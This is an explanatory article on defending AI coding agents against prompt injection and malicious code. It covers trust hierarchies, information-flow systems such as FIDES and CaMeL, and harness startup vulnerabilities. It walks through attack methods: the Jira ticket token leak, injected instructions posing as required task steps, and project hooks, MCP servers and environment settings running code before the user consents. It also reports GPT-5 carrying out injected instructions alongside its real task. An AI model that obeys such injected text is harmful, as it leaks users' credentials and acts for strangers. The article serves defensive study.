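# Distrusting external content, and reviewing and signing code before an AI agent runs it

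## What does an AI agent run, and what are review and signing meant to guarantee?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, to complete a task. The model produces only text. A program called the harness passes text to the model, runs the commands it writes and enforces permissions. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are harnesses for programming work. Much of what an agent handles is external content, meaning anything that neither its user nor its operator wrote, such as web pages, source repositories, bug reports and the replies of online tools. Some of it is text and some is software that the agent will run, and an attacker can hide something harmful in either.

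Two safeguards address the problem. The first is to treat everything from outside as possibly hostile, so that the agent never gives a sentence on a web page the authority of a user's request. The second is to run code only after someone has reviewed it and a check has confirmed where it came from. The safeguards depend on each other because a hostile sentence can lead an agent to install hostile code, and the extensions that agents install now contain instructions for the agent.

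### What comes in with one request

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository (a project's source files and their history) and asks an AI agent to install the project and make its tests pass. The agent starts with the README, the project's introduction, which usually gives the installation commands. It may then read bug reports, changelogs and error messages. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, counts all of these as possible sources of instructions once an agent reads them. Prompt injection is text in external content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

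The repository's configuration files can have a more direct effect. Some, such as AGENTS.md, hold standing instructions that the harness loads at startup. Others define hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. According to Datadog Security Labs, editor tasks, environment settings and ordinary executables in the folder can also influence what runs.

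The agent also fetches packages, the ready-made libraries the project depends on, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package can include scripts that run during installation. If a test fails because a library is missing, the agent may choose one itself. Models sometimes suggest package names that don't exist, and OWASP warns that attackers watch for these names and register malicious packages under them.

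The developer has probably also given the agent some extensions. One kind of extension is a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three loading stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. When the model matches a request to a skill's description, it reads that skill's full instructions. The agent then opens supporting files or runs the bundled scripts if the instructions call for it. The model receives only a script's output, never its source code.

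A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, hooks and tool connections. Installing one in Claude Code also installs any other plugins it declares as dependencies. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off by default for third-party ones. The tool connections lead to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared format, the Model Context Protocol. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, a plugin's servers start automatically when the user enables the plugin. Some servers run on somebody else's machine. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator of such a server can change what it returns without changing the plugin's repository, so reviewers have no change to inspect.

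Last, the agent runs code that it writes itself. To make tests pass, it edits the program, runs it, and often writes small scripts to find out what went wrong. Coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, as NVIDIA's security testers note in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

### Whose permissions it all uses

Unless someone has arranged otherwise, everything on this list runs with the user's permissions. A test or installation script can read any cloud credentials, login keys and private source code that the user can. Anthropic warns that hook commands run with "your full user permissions", and a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can.

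A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, only partly changes this. NVIDIA's testers note that many harnesses sandbox only shell commands, leaving hooks, MCP start-up commands and skill scripts unrestricted. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local privileges under Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation as an option. A user therefore cannot tell from the skill alone how much damage it could do, because that depends on where it runs.

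A person does not necessarily approve each step. In manual mode, Claude Code requests approval before it edits files, runs tests or executes anything beyond a built-in set of read-only commands. But Anthropic has made auto mode the usual starting mode in the terminal, and in that mode a second model reviews the actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. People who face constant prompts also start to approve them without reading them, which NVIDIA's testers call habituation.

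### Why sentences need checking as well as code

In older software, a text file of instructions was documentation, and a mistake in it could mislead only a human reader. But a skill's instructions enter the model's context with the same authority as the system prompt, and nothing separates what the skill's author wrote from data the skill picks up as it runs. Li and colleagues contrast this with databases, where a well-made query sends the command and the user's data through separate channels, so the data cannot be run as a command.

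Red Hat concludes that a reviewer should read a skill file as if it were code running with full permissions. Code analysis tools don't help, because the harmful part may be three ordinary English sentences in a two-hundred-line file.

The comparison with code is inexact because a processor executes whatever it receives, while a model may ignore a suspicious instruction. Li and colleagues cite tests in which models reacted differently to the same malicious skill. This arguably makes the reviewer's job harder, since a reviewer can, at least in principle, work out what a script will do, but cannot foresee everything a model will do with a page of advice across all the requests users might make.

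### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Before any of this runs, a careful user would want to know who published it, whether it has changed since, whether anyone has reviewed it, and whether it is safe.

A signature helps answer the first two questions by proving cryptographically that the holder of a given key or identity endorsed exact bytes. It relies on a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. A user can also keep a pin, a record of the exact version or digest they approved, and have the harness refuse anything else. Registries can control who publishes through trusted publishing, which accepts a release from a named build workflow instead of from someone holding a long-lived password or token. All of these mechanisms work the same way whether a file is harmless or harmful.

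Review is a separate step in which a person reads the code, or a scanner (an automated tool based on rules or on a model) looks for harmful code or instructions. But reviewers usually read source code, while users often install a file that a build system made from it, and the two may not match. A provenance attestation connects them with a signed statement of which source and build system produced the file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard that grades how far provenance deserves trust, so that a review of the source can still count for the finished file. This evidence matters only if someone checks it against a verification policy before the code runs. The policy defines which signer, source and digest are acceptable.

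Apple's rules for Mac software separate signing from malware checking unusually clearly. Since macOS 10.15, an app from outside the App Store runs under the default settings only if the developer has signed it with a certificate issued by Apple and Apple has notarized it. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains that the signature shows that nobody has altered the app since the developer signed it, while notarization shows that Apple received a copy, checked it for known malware and found none. Different people can carry out the two steps. Neither step shows that a person has read the source, and new malware can pass both.

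No certificate settles the fourth question, whether the code is safe. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package has no malicious code; it gives developers a verifiable link to the source, which they can audit. SLSA likewise does not cover code quality or producers who intend harm. Safety also depends on what the code is for. Reading cloud credentials is reasonable for a deployment tool but alarming in a skill that converts PDF files, so a reviewer has to judge the code against its stated purpose.

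### Older systems that refuse unapproved code

Phones have enforced a version of code review and signing for years. On an iPhone, all executable code must be signed with an Apple-issued certificate, and the system stops third-party apps from loading unsigned code or modifying themselves as they run. Apple verifies each developer's real-world identity before it issues the certificate. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* presents this check as a deterrent. Apple also reviews the apps in its store to help ensure that they generally work as described and have no obvious bugs. Apple therefore runs separate mechanisms for verifying developers' identity, protecting code integrity and reviewing apps.

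Google built a stricter check for its own data centres. Borg is the system that schedules Google's programs across its machines, and it launches by Google's count more than 4 billion containers a week, a container being a program packaged with what it needs to run. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* sets out what normally has to happen first:

1. At least one engineer other than the author approves the change to the source code.
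2. An isolated build system turns the source into a program and signs a record of the sources, dependencies and settings it used.
3. When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg checks it against a policy for that service. Unless the program complies, Borg does not start it or issue the credentials it would need to reach other services.

The third step applies even when the person asking is authorized to deploy. Start-up settings and policy changes go through the same review as code. The system rejects any package without proper metadata, according to an earlier summary (Google, 2019). SLSA, an open standard, later adopted the main ideas.

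Google lets an engineer override the check in an emergency, with a written justification and an automatic notice to the central security team. It often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers make to the third-party code it uses. Some work, such as the iterative development of machine-learning code, does not suit human review before each run, so Google relies on other controls there.

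### What changes when an agent does the installing

Third-party code and rapid trial and error are exceptions at Google, but they make up most of a coding agent's work. Review and signing are least suited to the code an agent writes for itself, which has no outside publisher or reviewed source and runs seconds after it is written. An iPhone would block such code, but a coding agent has to run it to do its job, so signing can cover only code that arrives ready-made.

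The choice of what to install also shifts from the user to the agent. A phone owner picks an app from a shop, but an agent may pick a package because a README named it, or a skill because its description seemed to fit the request. In both of the agent's cases, the publisher wrote the text that determined the choice. The user's consent also covers more than it appears to. Li and colleagues find that approving a skill once covers everything the skill later directs, in every future session, and that the approval attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents. The approval therefore still applies after someone changes the contents.

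Finally, no single authority is responsible for the supply of plugins and skills. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, which ran from 2023 to 2024, went through mandatory review and executed on the provider's servers, but few developers or users adopted them. Their successors are easier to write and face fewer checks. Red Hat describes the Claude Code plugin marketplace as having no centralized vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing. Some central vetting now exists, because Anthropic checks each version of a plugin before listing it in its own directory. According to Li and colleagues, the major community marketplaces for skills still require no security review.

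### Who the attacker might be

Three kinds of attacker matter here, and each calls for a different defence.

An outsider controls some content or code that the agent may come across. They can write a bug report, or publish a package under a name close to a popular one, as happened with Browserify, a JavaScript tool. According to Li and colleagues, they can also publish in skill marketplaces under any identity and inflate the download counts. An outsider can even give a malicious package a valid signature with their own key, so a signature helps only if the verification policy already specifies the expected publisher.

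Sometimes the publisher is the attacker, either from the start or later. SLSA's catalogue of real cases includes SpySheriff, a malicious program sold as protection against spyware, and SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with repository access redirected funds. In such cases, the signature and provenance are genuine. Independent review can help, along with a pin that keeps users on the reviewed version.

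The third attacker takes over an honest publisher or its build system. Intruders on the source server for the programming language PHP added two malicious changes to its code. At Codecov, which makes tools for testing software, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected source. Provenance is harder to rely on in a case like SolarWinds, where the attackers controlled the build system that generates it. SLSA's higher levels exist largely to make such provenance difficult to forge. Google treats a rogue employee and a thief with an employee's password as one problem, insider risk, because a rule against acting alone restrains both.

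Li and colleagues also assume an attacker who cannot break the cryptography, alter the model or force anyone to install a skill. Such an attacker can still do a lot of harm. The researchers report a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, collecting login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines and automated build systems.

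## Why should an agent treat everything it reads as hostile?

An agent should treat everything it reads as hostile because a language model cannot reliably distinguish information from commands. Most of what it reads, such as bug reports and READMEs, is harmless, but an attacker needs to slip only one command into one place the agent will look. Treating content as hostile means deciding in advance that it has no authority to direct the agent, without assuming that it is false.

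### No boundary inside the prompt

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. A website that looks up a customer sends its database a command in the query language SQL. If the programmer builds the command by pasting in the visitor's input, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers fix this with parameterized queries, which leave an empty slot in the command and send the input separately.

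David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads people. The database fix works because the engine already handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model makes no such distinction. It receives the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token.

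David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it for interview. The model behind the tool may comply. Developers can put tags around the CV, tell the model that the CV is only data, or train the model to give such text less weight. These measures make the model less likely to obey the hidden line, but none of them guarantees that it won't. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025.

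David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Filters that look for known phrases offer little protection, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whichever party's information it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers should have only the tools its owner would be willing to give those strangers.

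### Who may authorize what

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the central part, the Chain of Command, as a way to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Each instruction has an authority level. In the February 2025 version, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, untrusted text ranked last, below even the adjustable defaults that OpenAI calls guidelines. Under the first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a model should by default treat any instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow".

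Anthropic calls the parties its model Claude works for "principals." Its document *Claude's new constitution* lists them as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* summarizes the rule: Claude should follow instructions only from principals, and trust information only if it trusts the source.

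For a coding agent, these rules come to roughly the following.

| Source of the text | What it may authorize | What it may not authorize |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and operator's instructions | The agent's purpose, its tools and the limits on users | Anything the model's maker forbids |
| User's instructions | Actions within the operator's limits, including the use of a named file as a guide | Anything beyond those limits |
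| Tool replies | Nothing; they report results and errors | New actions, or disclosure of data |
| Repository files | Nothing by default; steps towards the task if the user has asked the agent to follow the file | Actions outside that task, such as reading unrelated credentials |
| Web pages | Nothing; they supply facts and suggestions | Commands, downloads or messages |
| Other agents' messages | Only what the user or operator has delegated to that agent | More than the sending agent could do itself, or anything it picked up from external content |

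The entry for other agents follows from the rule about dropping privileges. An agent that has read a stranger's web page can repeat the stranger's instruction in its own words, so its message should have no more authority than the page. Repository files are the most awkward entry because harnesses take standing instructions, and even commands, from some of them, no matter who wrote them.

A model that follows these rules must judge where each sentence came from and how much authority it has. Injected text is designed to make the model judge wrongly, so the published rules cannot guarantee that the model will do what they prescribe.

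### The lethal trifecta

How much an attacker can steal through an injection depends on what the agent can access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to find private data and send it out.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) illustrates this with a published attack involving Jira, a program software teams use to track their work. A company has linked Jira to its customer-support system, so a complaint from anyone becomes a Jira ticket. An employee asks an agent to look through the tickets. In one of them, an attacker has asked for login tokens to be listed in a comment on the ticket. The agent finds the tokens and posts the comment, which the public can read.

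Removing any one element of the trifecta would have stopped the leak. If the agent had read only tickets written by staff, it would not have seen the attacker's request. If it had run somewhere without login tokens, it would have had none to leak. If it had been unable to post comments or contact outside addresses, the tokens would have stayed inside the company. The last two measures work even when the injection fools the model completely, so the trifecta is useful to a designer who cannot rely on the model's judgement.

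Each element is hard to remove entirely. A coding agent needs the source code, which may itself be private. Outlets are easy to overlook, since even loading an image from a website can send data out in the image's address. *Agentic AI and Security* therefore recommends splitting the work. One session examines the private code and notes what it needs to know, a separate session searches the web without access to the code, and a final session uses the results to write the fix. A person reads the notes before they pass from one session to the next. This review is important because the search results bring text derived from the open web into a session with private code.

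The trifecta covers data theft but not other kinds of damage. An agent with no access to secrets and no way to send data out can still delete files, or add a malicious package to a program's dependencies, which are then installed on other people's machines.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

One defence is to make the model better at ignoring injections, and Anthropic's published figures show large gains within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a late-2025 model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, that last figure would be about 99%, so attacks evidently failed in some scenarios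 however often the attacker tried.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, released in July 2026, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and real attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

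Opus 5.5 followed in September. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the things developers need to handle. The weakness is probably because a pasted email arrives inside the user's own message, which normally contains instructions the model should follow.

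Attack success rates also vary with the setting, so a low rate in one setting is little evidence of a low rate in another. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

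Tests across many models give higher numbers. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a model, or 15.4% as measured by fixed checks. The average includes models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so it overstates the risk for someone using the best current model. The GPT-5 results are more troubling for users who rely on noticing an attack, because the model often mistook instructions injected into files and tool outputs for legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the requested work. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so users can't infer from a completed task that the agent did nothing else.

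Measurements of attack success can be badly wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored identical records of agents' actions and found that one scoring method gave an attack success rate of 21.7% when the true rate was 1.2%. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, for any purpose. Another fault dropped 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them but still counted each as a trial. After corrections, the rate for one small open model fell from 62.8% to zero. That model had read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks and declined to follow it every time.

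Tests can also be too easy, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants, and attackers could revise an attack after seeing how it scored. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

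Two of those defences tried to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised them above 95%. Successful attacks often presented the malicious request as a step the task required, whereas the designers had assumed that attackers would try to distract the model from the task. *INFUSE* later found that GPT-5 also confused malicious requests with required steps.

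Nasr and colleagues' percentages are out of date, since models have improved a good deal, but their objection to fixed lists of attacks still applies. Anthropic now measures attackers' success over repeated attempts, which is a better test, although 15 attempts is not many for an attacker who may have weeks.

### Tracking where data came from

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an injection and have ordinary software make the final decision. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, labels each piece of data, carries the label along as a program uses the data, and checks it before an action goes ahead.

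Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply this technique to agents. Both build on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but does not normally see untrusted content. A quarantined model without tools can read that content.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed. The planner writes its plan as code. When a tool returns untrusted data, the system stores it in a variable, a named container that the planner can pass to another tool without seeing inside. The quarantined model can process the contents separately, and labels determine which tool calls may proceed. Because the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, a web page cannot add a step. For the same reason, CaMeL cannot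 handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", where the steps are unknown until someone reads the list.

FIDES is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a procedure that works as follows.

1. FIDES labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and records who may read it. The user's request normally starts as trusted and public. Each tool labels the fields it returns, so the body of an email can be untrusted while its date is trusted.
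2. Anything derived from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. In symbols, T ⊔ U = U. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text that draws on both.
3. When a tool returns a field with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The conversation stays trusted.
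4. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable with the inherited label. The planner can also open a variable and read it, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted.
5. Before a tool call runs, FIDES compares its labels with a policy. A call with label ℓ and arguments labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ may proceed only if ℓ ⊑ π and each ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ. Here π and πᵢ are the most restrictive labels the policy accepts, and ⊑ means "no more restricted than".

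Two policies provide most of the protection. The first permits a consequential action only if the planner chose it in a trusted conversation. The second permits a tool to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

Suppose a user wants an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, and one email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. The planner fetches the emails but receives only variable names. It has the quarantined model summarize them, which puts the summary in another variable, and then sends that variable to the colleague. The attacker's instruction reaches the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The instruction may still spoil the summary, for instance by causing the model to leave it empty, because FIDES protects the choice of action and recipient but cannot ensure that the text is accurate.

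Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the model GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workplaces. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let through 21 without its policy checks and none with them. The ordinary agent also blocked every attack with the same checks, so the security comes from the checks. The variables are meant to recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks, as the completion rates without an attack show.

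| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A better model reduces the loss in task completion. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better. Kolluri and colleagues say systems like FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, and consider the two systems' guarantees comparable.

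The zero in the security results depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which real developers can't do because they don't know where the next attack will come from. The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, including the tool descriptions given to the planner. It therefore doesn't cover a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions, or a malicious skill if the harness treats the skill's instructions as trusted. The defense in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* also leaves a smaller gap, since someone who can observe the order of an agent's tool calls may infer a little about the private data behind them.

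AgentDojo covers office tasks, but coding agents spend much of their time running shell commands. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same kind of labels and policies to a command shell built for agents.

### Is an agent that trusts nothing any use?

An agent could hardly fix a bug or install a project if it ignored everything it read. The usual answer is to let content inform an action without authorizing it. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the error message points to line 40 of a file. The agent can use the message to find the problem, but its permission to edit the file comes from the user's request. If the message also contains a request for a copy of the user's login keys, the agent has no permission to provide one, because the user only asked it to repair the test.

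FIDES can apply this distinction even when the next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to check some emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner queries the quarantined model for whether there is a request, and the output is restricted to yes or no. A one-bit answer can't carry an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. An attacker could still add a bogus meeting to the calendar, but could not make the agent send a bank transfer.

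Kolluri and colleagues also dispute how earlier studies measured the loss of usefulness from protecting an agent. Those studies made the protected agent work without human help and compared it with an unprotected agent that needed no permission for anything. Many real agents ask a person before each consequential action. Compared with those agents, an agent that uses labels needs fewer approvals, because it asks only when a call fails the policy check. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked every time could complete 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the researchers' own system, Prudentia, which gives the planner the policies, completed 59.1%.

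The comparison is somewhat too favorable to labels if the alternative is Claude Code's auto mode, which seldom interrupts the user, although the model that reviews actions there can also make mistakes. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and website. None succeeded against Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks and never asked for approval. But the tasks were easy for this design, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text.

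### When the task is to follow the README

The distinction between informing and authorizing fails when a user says, "Install this project by following the README." The user has authorized an outcome but left the steps to a file that a stranger wrote. In that file, an instruction to install a certain package is both information about the project and a command to the agent.

Costa and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the planner reads the file, FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks the payment or the change of account details. The researchers count these failures as intended behaviour because the system cannot distinguish an honest bill from a forged one, but the user's bill remains unpaid. Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads made up 43.8% of the banking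 set and 42.9% of the Slack set, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

The privilege rule that David C recommends is equally strict about the README. The README's author has no right to run anything on the user's machine, so an agent following the README should have none either. The agent could still do the installation in an isolated environment that contains nothing of value, if that is enough for the user's purpose.

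To proceed on the real machine, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the file, which the system then relabels as trusted. For a harmless email with ten tasks in it, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Endorsing a long README is risky, because the user vouches for every line, including any they skimmed, and the policy will no longer stop actions that come from the file.

A narrower option would limit what the README can decide. The quarantined model could report which of a few familiar installation tools the project uses, and the planner could choose from that list. The package name is harder to restrict, since it can be almost any string, and an attacker can register a package and then write a README that recommends it. Labeling the name as coming from a stranger doesn't establish whether the package is the one the user would want. To judge that, the agent needs evidence from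 outside the README, such as who published the package and whether anyone has reviewed that exact version. The README can't supply this evidence, because an attacker who can name a malicious package there can also name the publisher and digest that the agent should expect.

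## When does opening a project already run its code?

A coding agent can run a project's code before the user types a request, so a check that waits for the first request may come too late. Cloning a repository only copies its files, but opening the folder in a harness does more. Before the model does any work, the harness reads the project's configuration, may start the MCP servers and hooks it finds there, and gathers information about the repository.

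Several harnesses therefore begin by asking whether the user trusts the folder. This trust prompt protects the user only if nothing from the project runs before the user answers and the user knows what accepting permits. Claude Code has had problems with both.

### Code that ran before the user answered

In July 2025, two researchers at the security company Check Point told Anthropic that hooks in a project's settings ran as soon as the user accepted Claude Code's trust prompt. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned only that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code asked before running ordinary shell commands, so the researchers expected it to ask before running hooks too, but their test hook opened the calculator without a further prompt. Anthropic responded in August with a more explicit warning.

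They then found a worse problem, now listed as CVE-2025-59536. A repository could include settings that approved its own MCP servers in advance, a convenience for teams that share a project. Claude Code acted on those settings before the user had answered the trust prompt, and the calculator opened on top of the prompt. Anthropic fixed this within three weeks by requiring the user's approval before the servers run, whatever the project's settings contain. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.0.111 as affected.

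A related flaw could leak the user's Anthropic API key without running any project code. A project setting could redirect Claude Code's network traffic, including the key, to another server before the user answered the prompt. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent nothing until the user accepts.

### What a yes covers

Even when the prompt comes first, a yes can permit more than the user expects. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports tests of what happens between accepting the trust prompt and typing a request. The testers avoided hooks, which developers already knew to look for, and found two other kinds of project setting that ran code:

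- In Codex, the project's configuration named an MCP server to run on the user's machine, and Codex started it immediately.
- In Claude Code, the project changed the environment settings, which are values the harness passes to the programs it starts. As a result, when Claude Code made its usual startup calls to Git, the version-control tool, it ran a program from the repository instead.

Neither case needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* tested Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185. It also warns against trying to block dangerous environment settings by name, because any program can give its own meaning to such a setting.

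The user had said yes in both tests, so the remaining issue is what they thought they were agreeing to. Since version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt has read "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. Utevsky points out in *TrustFall* that the older prompt warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. The newer prompt has neither the warning nor that option. It also refers only to files "here", although an MCP server can read login keys and other projects anywhere in the user's account.

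Utevsky, who works for the security company Adversa AI, found the same behaviour in three other command-line agents. Gemini CLI listed the project's servers by name, Cursor CLI gave a general warning about MCP, and Copilot CLI did not mention MCP. All four tools selected "yes" by default, so pressing Enter was enough to accept.

Anthropic declined the report, saying that accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration. Utevsky doesn't dispute that boundary, but argues that users cannot give informed consent to something the prompt leaves out. Anthropic's treatment of another setting supports the argument. If a project tries to turn off Claude Code's permission checks, the user gets a separate red warning with "No, exit" selected by default. Starting an MCP server gives the project at least as much power, yet there was no second warning. A clearer prompt would still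 have limits, since users can learn little about what servers do from a list of their names.

Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that Anthropic's official GitHub Action runs Claude Code on automated build systems without a terminal, so the prompt never appears. An outsider who proposes a change to a project could therefore start a program that reads whatever credentials the build machine holds. A company can block automatic approval of project servers through centrally managed settings, which no repository can override, but Adversa's chief technology officer said that few do. By contrast, version 0.169.0 of OpenAI's Codex, released in November 2026, leaves a project's configuration and MCP servers disabled during unattended runs unless someone has explicitly trusted the folder, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*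 (2026).

### Approving a hook instead of a folder

OpenAI has also made approval in Codex more specific. Datadog Security Labs traces the first three of these changes, and *Codex CLI v0.150.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the last.

| Codex version | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.122.0 | Untrusted projects can no longer load hooks or rules about which commands may run |
| 0.129.0 | Codex computes a digest of each hook's exact definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it |
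| 0.131.0 | A full review screen appears at startup |
| 0.150.0 | Untrusted projects can no longer supply standing instructions through AGENTS.md |

According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, when the user approves a hook, Codex records the approval against the digest of the hook's current definition. If the definition changes, the digest no longer matches, and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. Plugin hooks go through the same process, so installing a plugin does not approve its hooks. Hooks set by a company's administrators are exempt, and automated jobs that vet hooks by other means can use an override.

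Approving a hook by its digest is stronger than trusting a folder because the folder's contents can change after the user has trusted it. Suppose a developer trusts a project in March, and in June an intruder adds a hook to it. With folder trust, the hook runs the next time the developer downloads the latest changes and opens the project. A digest check would block it because nobody has approved the new hook. Approving by digest also means the developer reviews a single command, which is easier to judge than an entire repository.

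However, the digest covers only the hook's definition. If the hook runs a script, someone can rewrite the script without changing the digest. Codex could include the script in the digest, but the script may call other files that the digest wouldn't cover. Developers would also have to approve the hook again after many ordinary edits, which would make habituation worse. In the version Datadog tested, the second review also applied only to hooks, so the MCP server started without one.

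### Miasma

In June 2026, attackers exploited these startup features on a large scale with a worm called Miasma. It steals credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, then uses them to plant itself in other projects that the victim can modify.

One of its first large targets was Red Hat. An intruder got into a GitHub account through a malicious extension for the editor VS Code, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). On May 29, the intruder used the account to add malicious code to Red Hat's packages and to alter configuration files so that other developers who opened the folders containing them would be infected too. In *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"*, the software supply-chain security company SafeDep counted 96 malicious versions of 32 packages. The SANS Internet Storm Center puts the packages' combined downloads at about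 80,000 a week. The malware ran when someone installed an affected version.

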